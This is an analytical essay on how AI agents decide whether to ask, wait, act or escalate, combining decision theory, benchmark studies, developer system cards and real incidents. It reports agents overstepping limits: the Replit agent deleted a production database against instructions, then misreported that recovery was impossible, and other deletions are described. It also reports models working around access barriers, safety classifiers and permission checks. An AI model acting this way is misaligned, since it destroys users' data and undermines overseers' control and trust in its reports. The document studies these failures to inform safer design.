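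The models in AgentAbstain mostly made the opposite mistake and acted too readily. The difference may be due to the design of the tests rather than to newer models being more cautious, because Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in both studies and behaved differently in each. It usually acted too readily with AgentAbstain's tools, but it often intervened needlessly in Li and colleagues' problems when the uncertainty was about the group's objective. Those problems were self-contained puzzles that listed asking as one of a few labelled responses, whereas in AgentAbstain the model had to stop a job in progress without being offered that option.

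The required answer format also affected scores. On a subset of the problems, GPT-6 Astra's score on pairs rose from 85.7% to 89.2% when Li and colleagues specified what each type of response had to contain, and to 95.2% when they also required evidence, such as the best action under each possibility. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved too. Requiring evidence may have helped because writing out the best action for each possible answer is the main step in calculating a question's value.

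Their rule ignores probabilities. The best choice depends on whether anyone needs the database copy, so the rule requires the agent to ask before deleting it, however unlikely it is that anyone does and however much would be lost by waiting. A high score on these problems shows that a model can recognize when an answer could change its choice, but not that it can judge whether asking is worthwhile.

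### Trying every available move

Records of past jobs show what an agent did and how it turned out, but not what would have happened if the agent had asked first. In a simulation, researchers can find out. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, saved the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and ran a separate copy for each move the agent could legally make. They distinguished four kinds of move:

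- asking the user;
- searching for information without changing anything;
- making a change that the agent can reverse;
- making a change that it cannot reverse.

In each copy, the experimenters forced the agent to make one kind of move for a single turn and then let it continue as it liked. This gave them 3,115 outcomes. They defined the utility of a move as:

Q = P(success) − λ × cost − η × P(critical error)

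The cost covers the questions and other interactions the job takes. A critical error is an irreversible action taken without the required authorization. λ and η are the weights on the two penalties. The experimenters then trained a small model, SURE-Act, to predict these quantities and choose what kind of move the agent makes next.

SURE-Act raised the average score on unfamiliar types of task by 0.058, 0.022 and 0.025 for three sizes of the Qwen3 model. These gains are small, and for two of the three sizes the uncertainty range across types of task included zero. Two rival decision rules that the experimenters adapted to the same environment scored about 0.30, roughly 0.15 below SURE-Act.

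The gains also depended on SURE-Act intervening less often. When it chose at almost every step, the score fell by 0.071. When it handed control back after choosing the same kind of move three times in a row, the score rose by 0.034. This may be because each training example showed a single forced move followed by the agent's normal behavior, so the predictions no longer apply if SURE-Act keeps intervening. A simple schedule of fixed moves with a similar number of interventions might have worked equally well, but the experiments could not distinguish between the two.

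Critical errors became more common in every evaluation where Liu and colleagues reported them. The choice of weights may partly explain this. In one set of training runs, λ and η were both 1, so an unauthorized irreversible action counted as no worse than one failed job. If the database agent's success is worth 10 and losing a needed copy is worth −100, η should be 10.

Running each move only once can also favor a move that usually does better over one that does better on average. Suppose experimenters could copy the database agent's entire situation, including the owner, and compare deleting at once with asking first. If asking carries a small penalty, deleting at once would turn out better in 95.5% of the copies. Asking does better only when someone needs the copy and the owner correctly says so, but it then saves 100, so it is better on average if the penalty is below 3.55. Training a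 model to prefer whichever move did better in each comparison could therefore teach it to delete without asking. Liu and colleagues prove that their ranking method can go wrong in this way, although they combine it with direct predictions of the outcomes. When they repeated the experiment three times, the best move changed at 345 of 725 decision points, so a single run is weak evidence of which move is best.

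### Deciding against a clock

In the experiments described so far, the agent's surroundings did not change while it decided. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, had models play six kinds of video game that kept running during each response. In a game of Snake, a model chose to turn left, which was safe when it saw the board. Its response took 824 milliseconds, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so the snake had moved one square further before it turned, and it died.

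One experiment used six games to compare GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, which scores a list of possible actions in about half a second. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol scored higher than Jev in five of the six. When they kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. No model averaged more than 16.62, so speed alone was not enough for a high score.

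In these games, an agent that waits continues with its last action, which may be fatal, and the delay may also change which action is right. The database agent's copy stays intact while it waits, so its delay can be treated as a fixed loss. Pan and colleagues also had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, try out corrections in paused games and write instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's average rose from 13.51 to 24.19. An agent that expects to have no time to think later can therefore benefit from deciding in advance how to respond to what it might see.

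A deadline is a sharper limit, because an answer that misses it has no effect. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, simulated a laboratory in which a model decides whether to accept or reject a sample. If its answer is late, the laboratory rejects the sample automatically. The value of an answer, v, is how much better it is than this default. One might estimate the value of a model by multiplying the average of v by the share of answers that arrive on time. But this is correct only if late answers are worth as much as punctual ones. If every answer is valid and a share t arrives on time, the estimate is too high by:

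t × (1 − t) × (average v of late answers − average v of punctual answers)

Claude Haiku 5.5 made each of 1,200 decisions twice, once directly and once after reasoning. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, 45% of the reasoned answers arrived on time. The on-time answers were worth 0.051 on average, and the late ones 0.251. The simple estimate of the value of reasoning under this deadline was 0.073 per decision, but the true value was only 0.023. Comparing similar decisions reduced the estimate to 0.047, still twice the true value.

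The model reasoned longest about the decisions where its answer was worth most. Answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning were worth 0.53 on average, and none met the deadline. Barazandeh and colleagues could not tell how much the reasoning itself improved these answers, since harder decisions may both take longer and leave more to gain. Either way, an agent working to a deadline cannot rely on its average response time, because it will probably be slower on the decisions where its answers are worth most.

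The best model also depended on the deadline. On a set of decisions with extra hard cases, Claude Opus 5.5's answers were worth 0.454 on average when it had enough time, close to the best possible 0.476. With a 2.1-second deadline, its average was 0.047, compared with 0.284 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 answering without reasoning first.

These figures assume that the laboratory rejects a sample when an answer is late. When Barazandeh and colleagues recalculated the results with acceptance as the default, late answers did far more harm. A designer who expects an agent to miss some deadlines should therefore choose a default that keeps later options open where possible, such as keeping the database copy.

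### When to hand a job over

An agent that doubts its own ability can pass the job to a stronger model. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats this as a decision about when to stop. A junior model works through a job in T steps and at each step has a credence B that it will succeed. Each further step costs κ, handing over costs γ, a wrong answer costs L, and the senior model is right with probability q. If the junior model hands over, the expected cost is γ + (1 − q)L. If it finishes the job itself, the expected cost from step t onwards is (T − t)κ + (1 − B)L. Comparing the two gives a simple rule, which is to hand over when:

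B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

In Shaikh's simulation, T is 40, q is 0.9, γ is 0.15, L is 1 and κ is 0.002. The threshold falls from 0.83 at the first step to 0.75 at the last. Since the junior model starts with a credence of 0.60, the rule makes it hand over most jobs almost immediately.

The rule goes wrong because it compares handing over now with never handing over. The junior model can also take another step and decide then, when there will be more evidence about whether it is on the right track, so continuing has a quasi-option value. Shaikh works backwards from the last step and finds that the threshold should stay between about 0.02 and 0.08 until the end, then jump to 0.75.

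| Rule | Jobs handed over | Correct answers | Average cost of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with never handing over | 68% | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| Allow for handing over later | 40% | 96.0% | 0.111 |

The senior model alone got 90.1% right, but Shaikh warns against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison because the simulated senior model is equally reliable on easy and hard jobs.

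Waiting until the last step is reasonable here because the junior model is only writing an answer. An agent that acts as it goes could have cancelled the flight or deleted the database copy by then, so it should treat each irreversible action as a last step.

The rule also depends on how well the junior model can predict its own failures. Shaikh proves that, at the simple threshold, the expected loss from using an estimated credence is at most L times its average error. When 30% of the failing jobs in the simulation looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the junior model handed over fewer jobs. A better threshold cannot correct this, because an overconfident model expects to succeed at jobs it will fail. A small test with two coding models supported two of Shaikh's three predictions, but it used a constant threshold instead of the optimal schedule.

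*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to individual actions. In simulated household tasks, a small model proposed each action, and a larger model made the decision instead when the small one was too uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty from the probabilities the small model gave to the words describing its action, which predicted mistakes better than the probabilities of the words in its reasoning.

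Qwen3-80B matched the larger GPT-5.2 on the household tasks by passing it about 15% of decisions. Qwen3-80B completed 68% of the tasks alone and 81% with help, while GPT-5.2 completed 78% alone. But passing decisions on at random already gave 77%, so most of the improvement came from getting help at all rather than from choosing when to get it. Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold to produce a chosen number of requests for help, regardless of what each action might destroy. An agent using the same threshold for every action would apply the same standard to deleting a database copy as to opening a drawer.

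### Values that a model encodes but does not use

These methods try to supply a judgment the agent seems to lack, but a model may contain the relevant information and still choose badly. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three open-weight models in a small maze and a simulated online shop. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a quantity from the numbers inside a model as it runs. Their probe predicted how valuable each available action would be, taking later steps into account.

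In 34–58% of the maze situations tested, the probe identified the best action while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In 40–44% of the product pairs in the shop, the probe picked the better product while the model preferred the worse one. The models were right on only half of the pairs, no better than chance, while the probe was right on more than 80%.

A probe's ability to extract a value does not prove that the model calculated it as a value, because the probe might combine facts about the maze that the model stores for other purposes. The probe was not relying on distance alone, since it also worked in places where the straight-line route was blocked. Luo and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity directly. Pushing the activity in the direction the probe used had small and inconsistent effects, but pushing it in the direction it naturally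 moves when an action becomes more valuable worked better. This second method raised the largest model's average reward in the shop from 0.36 to 0.45.

This is some evidence that the models did not use what they had already computed. The models tested in AgentAbstain similarly went ahead after seeing a warning sign. In laboratory-style tasks, models wrote that they would explore, then chose experiments close to ones they had tried. But the models Luo and colleagues studied are small and old by current standards. The probe also measured the value of moves towards a known goal, so it is unclear whether a model encodes the value of asking or of waiting for an answer.

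### What the sandboxes leave out

In AgentAbstain and in the puzzles about apartments and meetings, the researchers decide in advance whether the agent should act. This makes scoring easy, but it removes the hardest part of the database problem, where either deleting or waiting can be right, depending on the odds and the harm from delay. Dong and colleagues and *Agents' Last Doubt* also weigh the downsides, so they can test whether asking was worthwhile, but the answer depends on weights the researchers chose. A more informative test, suggested by the off-switch game, would keep the job the same and vary the stakes, the delay or the overseer's reliability.

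Simulated users also answer promptly. In a follow-up to their puzzles, Li and colleagues gave the model its answer in the next turn of the conversation, and GPT-6 Astra then completed 99% of the tasks. The database owner, by contrast, will not reply until tomorrow. Until then, the agent has to leave the copy alone, get on with other work and remember why it stopped. It may also have asked the same owner five other questions that day. Asking a question and waiting for the answer are different skills, so an agent that does well in a sandbox could still fail at this.

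Researchers can try every move only if they can save and copy the environment, which real systems rarely allow. Copying a company's server, for example, would not reproduce the finance team that might need the old database next month. For the actions that matter most, researchers will usually have to estimate what the alternatives would have led to.

Sandboxes also limit the damage an agent can do, which makes it hard to judge how serious a mistake would have been. Three of the models tested in AgentAbstain tried to transfer $5 million without a proper basis, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money. The experiment does not show how often a deployed agent would have such an opportunity, or whether a bank or a colleague would stop the transfer in time.

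## What deployed agents do, and what their developers tell them to do

Outside a sandbox, an agent's mistakes can destroy real data. In the best-known case, from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code. On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

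Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), and to show him all proposed changes first, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). Asking him would have taken one message, and waiting for a reply during the freeze would have lost almost nothing. But a better estimate of the value of asking would not have helped, because the agent ignored instructions it already had.

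The agent was also wrong that the deletion was irreversible. It told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database because it had destroyed every version. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces a post in which Lemkin writes that the rollback did work, while Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) says he recovered the data manually. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes, so the agent could have checked before it answered. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page still lists a significant loss of data and says the false claim delayed recovery.

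Lemkin shared screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of why it deleted the database, because a model can write a plausible confession whatever caused its mistake. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) discusses recent accusations that Claude, Anthropic's model, secretly sabotages its users' projects, and argues that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything.

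### Later incidents

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database after mistaking a production environment, which real users depend on, for a test one. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that backups restored only part of the data. Unlike Replit's agent, which had ignored an instruction, Claude was wrong about a fact. Waiting alone would not have corrected the mistake. Claude probably would have caught it by checking which environment it was connected to, or by naming the database to the developer and asking for approval.

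Mistakes of this kind matter even when they are very unlikely. Deleting the old database copy had an expected utility of 4.5 on the assumption that the agent knew which database it was deleting. Suppose there is a small probability m that it is connected to the production database instead, whose loss has a utility of −10,000. Deleting is then worth 4.5 × (1 − m) − 10,000m, which is negative if m is above about 0.00045, or 1 in 2,200. An agent should therefore check what it is connected to before it deletes anything, even if it is 99.9% sure.

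In October 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server and that the show could not air. Asking the production team about the files would have taken far less time than the months of editing the agent erased.

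A backup makes a deletion reversible only if it works, so an agent also needs to estimate how likely that is. Suppose the database agent believes it has a 95% chance of restoring a needed copy from a backup, at a loss of 5. The expected loss from deleting a needed copy is then 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 9.75 instead of 100. Even after the owner answers "needed", which raises the agent's credence that the copy is needed to 0.32, deleting has an expected utility of about 3.7, so the agent would delete it. If the real chance of restoring the copy is only 50%, the expected utility is about −10. Testing the backup first is therefore another way to gather information before an irreversible choice.

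An attempt to repair a mistake can be irreversible too. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error. Another Tom's Hardware article, *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, reports that a safety system had switched the session to an older model, Opus 4.8, before the deletion. This is probably the incident that Habbe describes as an attempt to clear out digital clutter. If the report of the switch is right, the model that began the job was relying on a replacement it had not chosen and may not have known about.

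Some of these deletions were fast. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. A person watching the screen would have had little chance of saving much, so any approval has to come before the command runs.

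These incidents show what can go wrong, but not how often. News outlets rarely report that an agent asked a sensible question, or that it deleted a file nobody needed. Several of the cases involve Claude, but this may only reflect how many developers use it. Without knowing how many deletions each model performs, we cannot use the reports to compare models or to tell whether agents are becoming more careful.

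### What developers measure before release

Developers' own tests produce rates of misaligned outcomes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in realistic workplace software, including email, web browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. In these tests, a misaligned outcome is an unintended consequence such as a data leak, an unauthorized payment or a destructive action.

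OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when the agent must pause for the user's approval. Users get this policy by default. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Outcome | Sol without policy | Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
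| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The written policy had a large effect on Sol and a small one on Astra, which suggests that Astra's training had already produced most of the behavior the policy requires. Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions is higher than its overall rate, so the rate for each type of outcome is presumably calculated over only the tasks where that outcome could occur.

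The zeros for destructive actions are encouraging, but how much they show depends on the number of tests, since an agent with no failures in 300 independent tests could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. The results also do not show how often Astra asked for approval or finished the job. An agent that stopped at every step would get a perfect score here, but not on AgentAbstain's paired jobs. But the tasks were harder than most real ones, so failure rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

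OpenAI also tested what its models do when they meet a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI wrote this test after it finished training Astra, so Astra could not have learned the answers, but most of the situations were low-stakes. In another new test, a second model had just blocked a command as unsafe. Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that even if a model never fails such tests, this does not prove it will respect every restriction elsewhere.

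To get closer to ordinary use, OpenAI simulated Astra's behavior on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated programs broader permissions than they needed.

Anthropic tested destructive actions more directly for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. It took transcripts of Claude Code sessions that contained a destructive action and had models continue from an earlier point. According to a page of notes on the card, titled *Claude Code*, Claude Opus 4.6 took a destructive action about 40% of the time when continuing its own transcripts, and Mythos Preview did so about 15% of the time on the same transcripts. Elsewhere, the same notes give ranges of 40–48% and 18–25%, so the direction of the difference is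 more certain than its size. These rates are also far higher than in normal use, because Anthropic chose sessions in which a model had taken a destructive action.

For later models, Anthropic mostly describes the changes in words. It reported that reckless and destructive actions were "substantially reduced" in Claude Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.7. Mythos 5, from June 2026, still sometimes took such actions to achieve users' goals. Anthropic's analyses of the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. This is better evidence than an apology because it comes from the moment of the action. It also resembles Luo and colleagues' finding that models can encode which action is best and still choose another.

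Anthropic also monitors its models while its own staff use them. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that this monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, the model started other agents with their permission checks disabled. Such behavior occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

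Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as "much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions". Anthropic's tests now include scenarios based on real incidents. Models seem to be getting more careful, but comparisons with earlier models do not show how often the newest one fails. OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own tests and score their own models, so we cannot use their figures to rank the two companies. These results do not cover Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

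### How people supervise agents

Tests before release cannot show how much freedom people will give an agent. Anthropic studied this using records of Claude Code and of its public API, through which other companies' software uses its models. According to *Measuring agent autonomy* on jc-aiwiki.pages.dev, about 80% of the tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message) made through the API had some safeguard, 73% had a human in the loop, and 0.8% were irreversible.

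The "irreversible" category includes actions like sending an email to a customer, so an irreversible action is not necessarily harmful. The rate is also measured per tool call, and one job can take many calls. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible and were spread at random, a job with 50 calls would have a 33% chance of including at least one. In practice, irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so fewer jobs would include any.

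The most useful figure for our purposes would be how many irreversible calls had no human in the loop, but the percentages above do not determine it. Of all calls, 27% had no human in the loop, and anywhere from none to all of the irreversible calls could have been among them.

People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *Measuring agent autonomy*, another summary of the study, reports that new users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to switch from approving each action in advance to watching for problems. Some of the difference may be because people who dislike working this way stop using the agent before they become experienced.

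Monitoring works well when an agent writes code that somebody can revert, but offers little protection against a database deletion that takes nine seconds. As users move from approving actions to monitoring them, safety depends more on whether the agent itself stops before an irreversible step.

There is some evidence that Claude Code does stop to ask. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. We would expect an agent that weighs the value of an answer to ask more often on harder tasks. The off-switch game suggests a stricter test, which is whether the agent also asks more when more is at stake, since frequent questions about the layout of a web page would not have prevented the loss of Lemkin's database.

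Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, and their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, according to the study text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That may be true on average, but a success rate does not measure how bad the failures are. If an agent succeeds more often but occasionally destroys something irreplaceable, people may be right to keep supervising it closely.

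### Written rules and expected value

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially cautious about potentially destructive actions, because the moment before such an action is usually when pausing for a person's confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Since waiting can take a lot of time, Anthropic also wants Claude to limit the delay by finding a way to ask someone a question, making its choices clear and reversible, and continuing to work in the meantime.

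In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI similarly tells them to weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against those of asking the user. When little is at stake, they should usually make a reasonable guess and state their assumptions. For longer jobs, OpenAI wants an agent to agree with the user on a scope of autonomy, including which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must pause.

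Most of this agrees with the calculations for the database copy, but the rules are difficult to apply. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* says that one of the harder unsolved problems in building agents is getting them to pursue the goals users would most want, which requires an agent to know when to stop and ask.

OpenAI's confirmation policy is less flexible. It requires approval before actions such as certain communications and purchases, even if the agent is confident that the user would agree. Suppose a similar policy covers deletions, and the database agent has a credence of 0.001 that anyone needs a particular file. A perfectly reliable answer would then raise expected utility by 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. If asking reduces utility by 0.5, an agent that compared these values would delete the file without asking, so the policy lowers expected utility by 0.4.

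But the calculation relies on the agent's credence, which may be wrong. If the agent mistakes production for test in more than about 0.4% of such cases, and somebody needs the file in all of those, asking every time is better. The agent cannot correct for a confusion it does not know about, but its developer can estimate how often such confusions happen and write a rule that allows for them. This is the strongest argument for a fixed rule, and the Opus 5 incident is an example of the problem.

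Anthropic went further in an earlier set of guidelines for Claude, which became public in late 2025. It wanted Claude to accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for lower variance, meaning a smaller spread of possible outcomes, especially in unfamiliar situations. Suppose the database agent can delete the copy, with an expected utility of 4.5, or move it to storage for a certain 4. An agent that maximizes expected utility would delete it, but under these guidelines the agent should probably move it, giving up 0.5 on average to remove a 5% chance of losing 100.

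Decision theorists could object that this counts the danger twice. The utility of −100 is already supposed to include everything bad about losing the copy, so an agent with the right utilities has no further reason to avoid variance. Risk aversion can also have strange effects, such as making an agent on Buchak's theory turn down a free answer.

One reply is that nobody knows whether an agent has the right utilities. Another is that many copies of the same model may make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 agents each delete a database copy. If the cases are independent, about 50 will delete a copy that was needed, and the total will almost certainly be close to the expected gain of 4,500. If the agents all rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 5% chance that all of them delete a needed copy, for a total of −100,000. The expected total is the same, but losing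 1,000 databases at once could do much more harm than losing them one at a time. An agent that considers only its own job would leave that extra harm out of its utilities.

In its constitution, Anthropic makes a related argument about human oversight. The company acknowledges that an AI that never resists correction will sometimes miss a chance to do good, but accepts this loss because people cannot yet verify an AI's motives and reasoning well enough to let it make exceptions.

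The main argument against a fixed preference for caution is that delay does harm too, sometimes irreversibly. A server may fail because nobody freed disk space in time. Users who get tired of approving harmless actions may also switch approvals off and lose the check before a dangerous one. A good rule would therefore require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse and could do serious damage, and let the agent decide whether to ask about the rest.

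A good rule does not guarantee good behavior. Lemkin's instructions to the Replit agent were clear, and Astra still had misaligned outcomes in 3.0% of OpenAI's tests with the confirmation policy in its instructions. After the deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from production ones. It also improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which the agent can plan but not change live code. Antipov likewise concludes from the Opus 5 case that giving an agent unlimited permissions is dangerous. Denying an agent permission to delete production data stops it from deleting that data because of a mistaken belief, but also stops it from doing so when it should, so somebody still has to decide which permissions each job needs.
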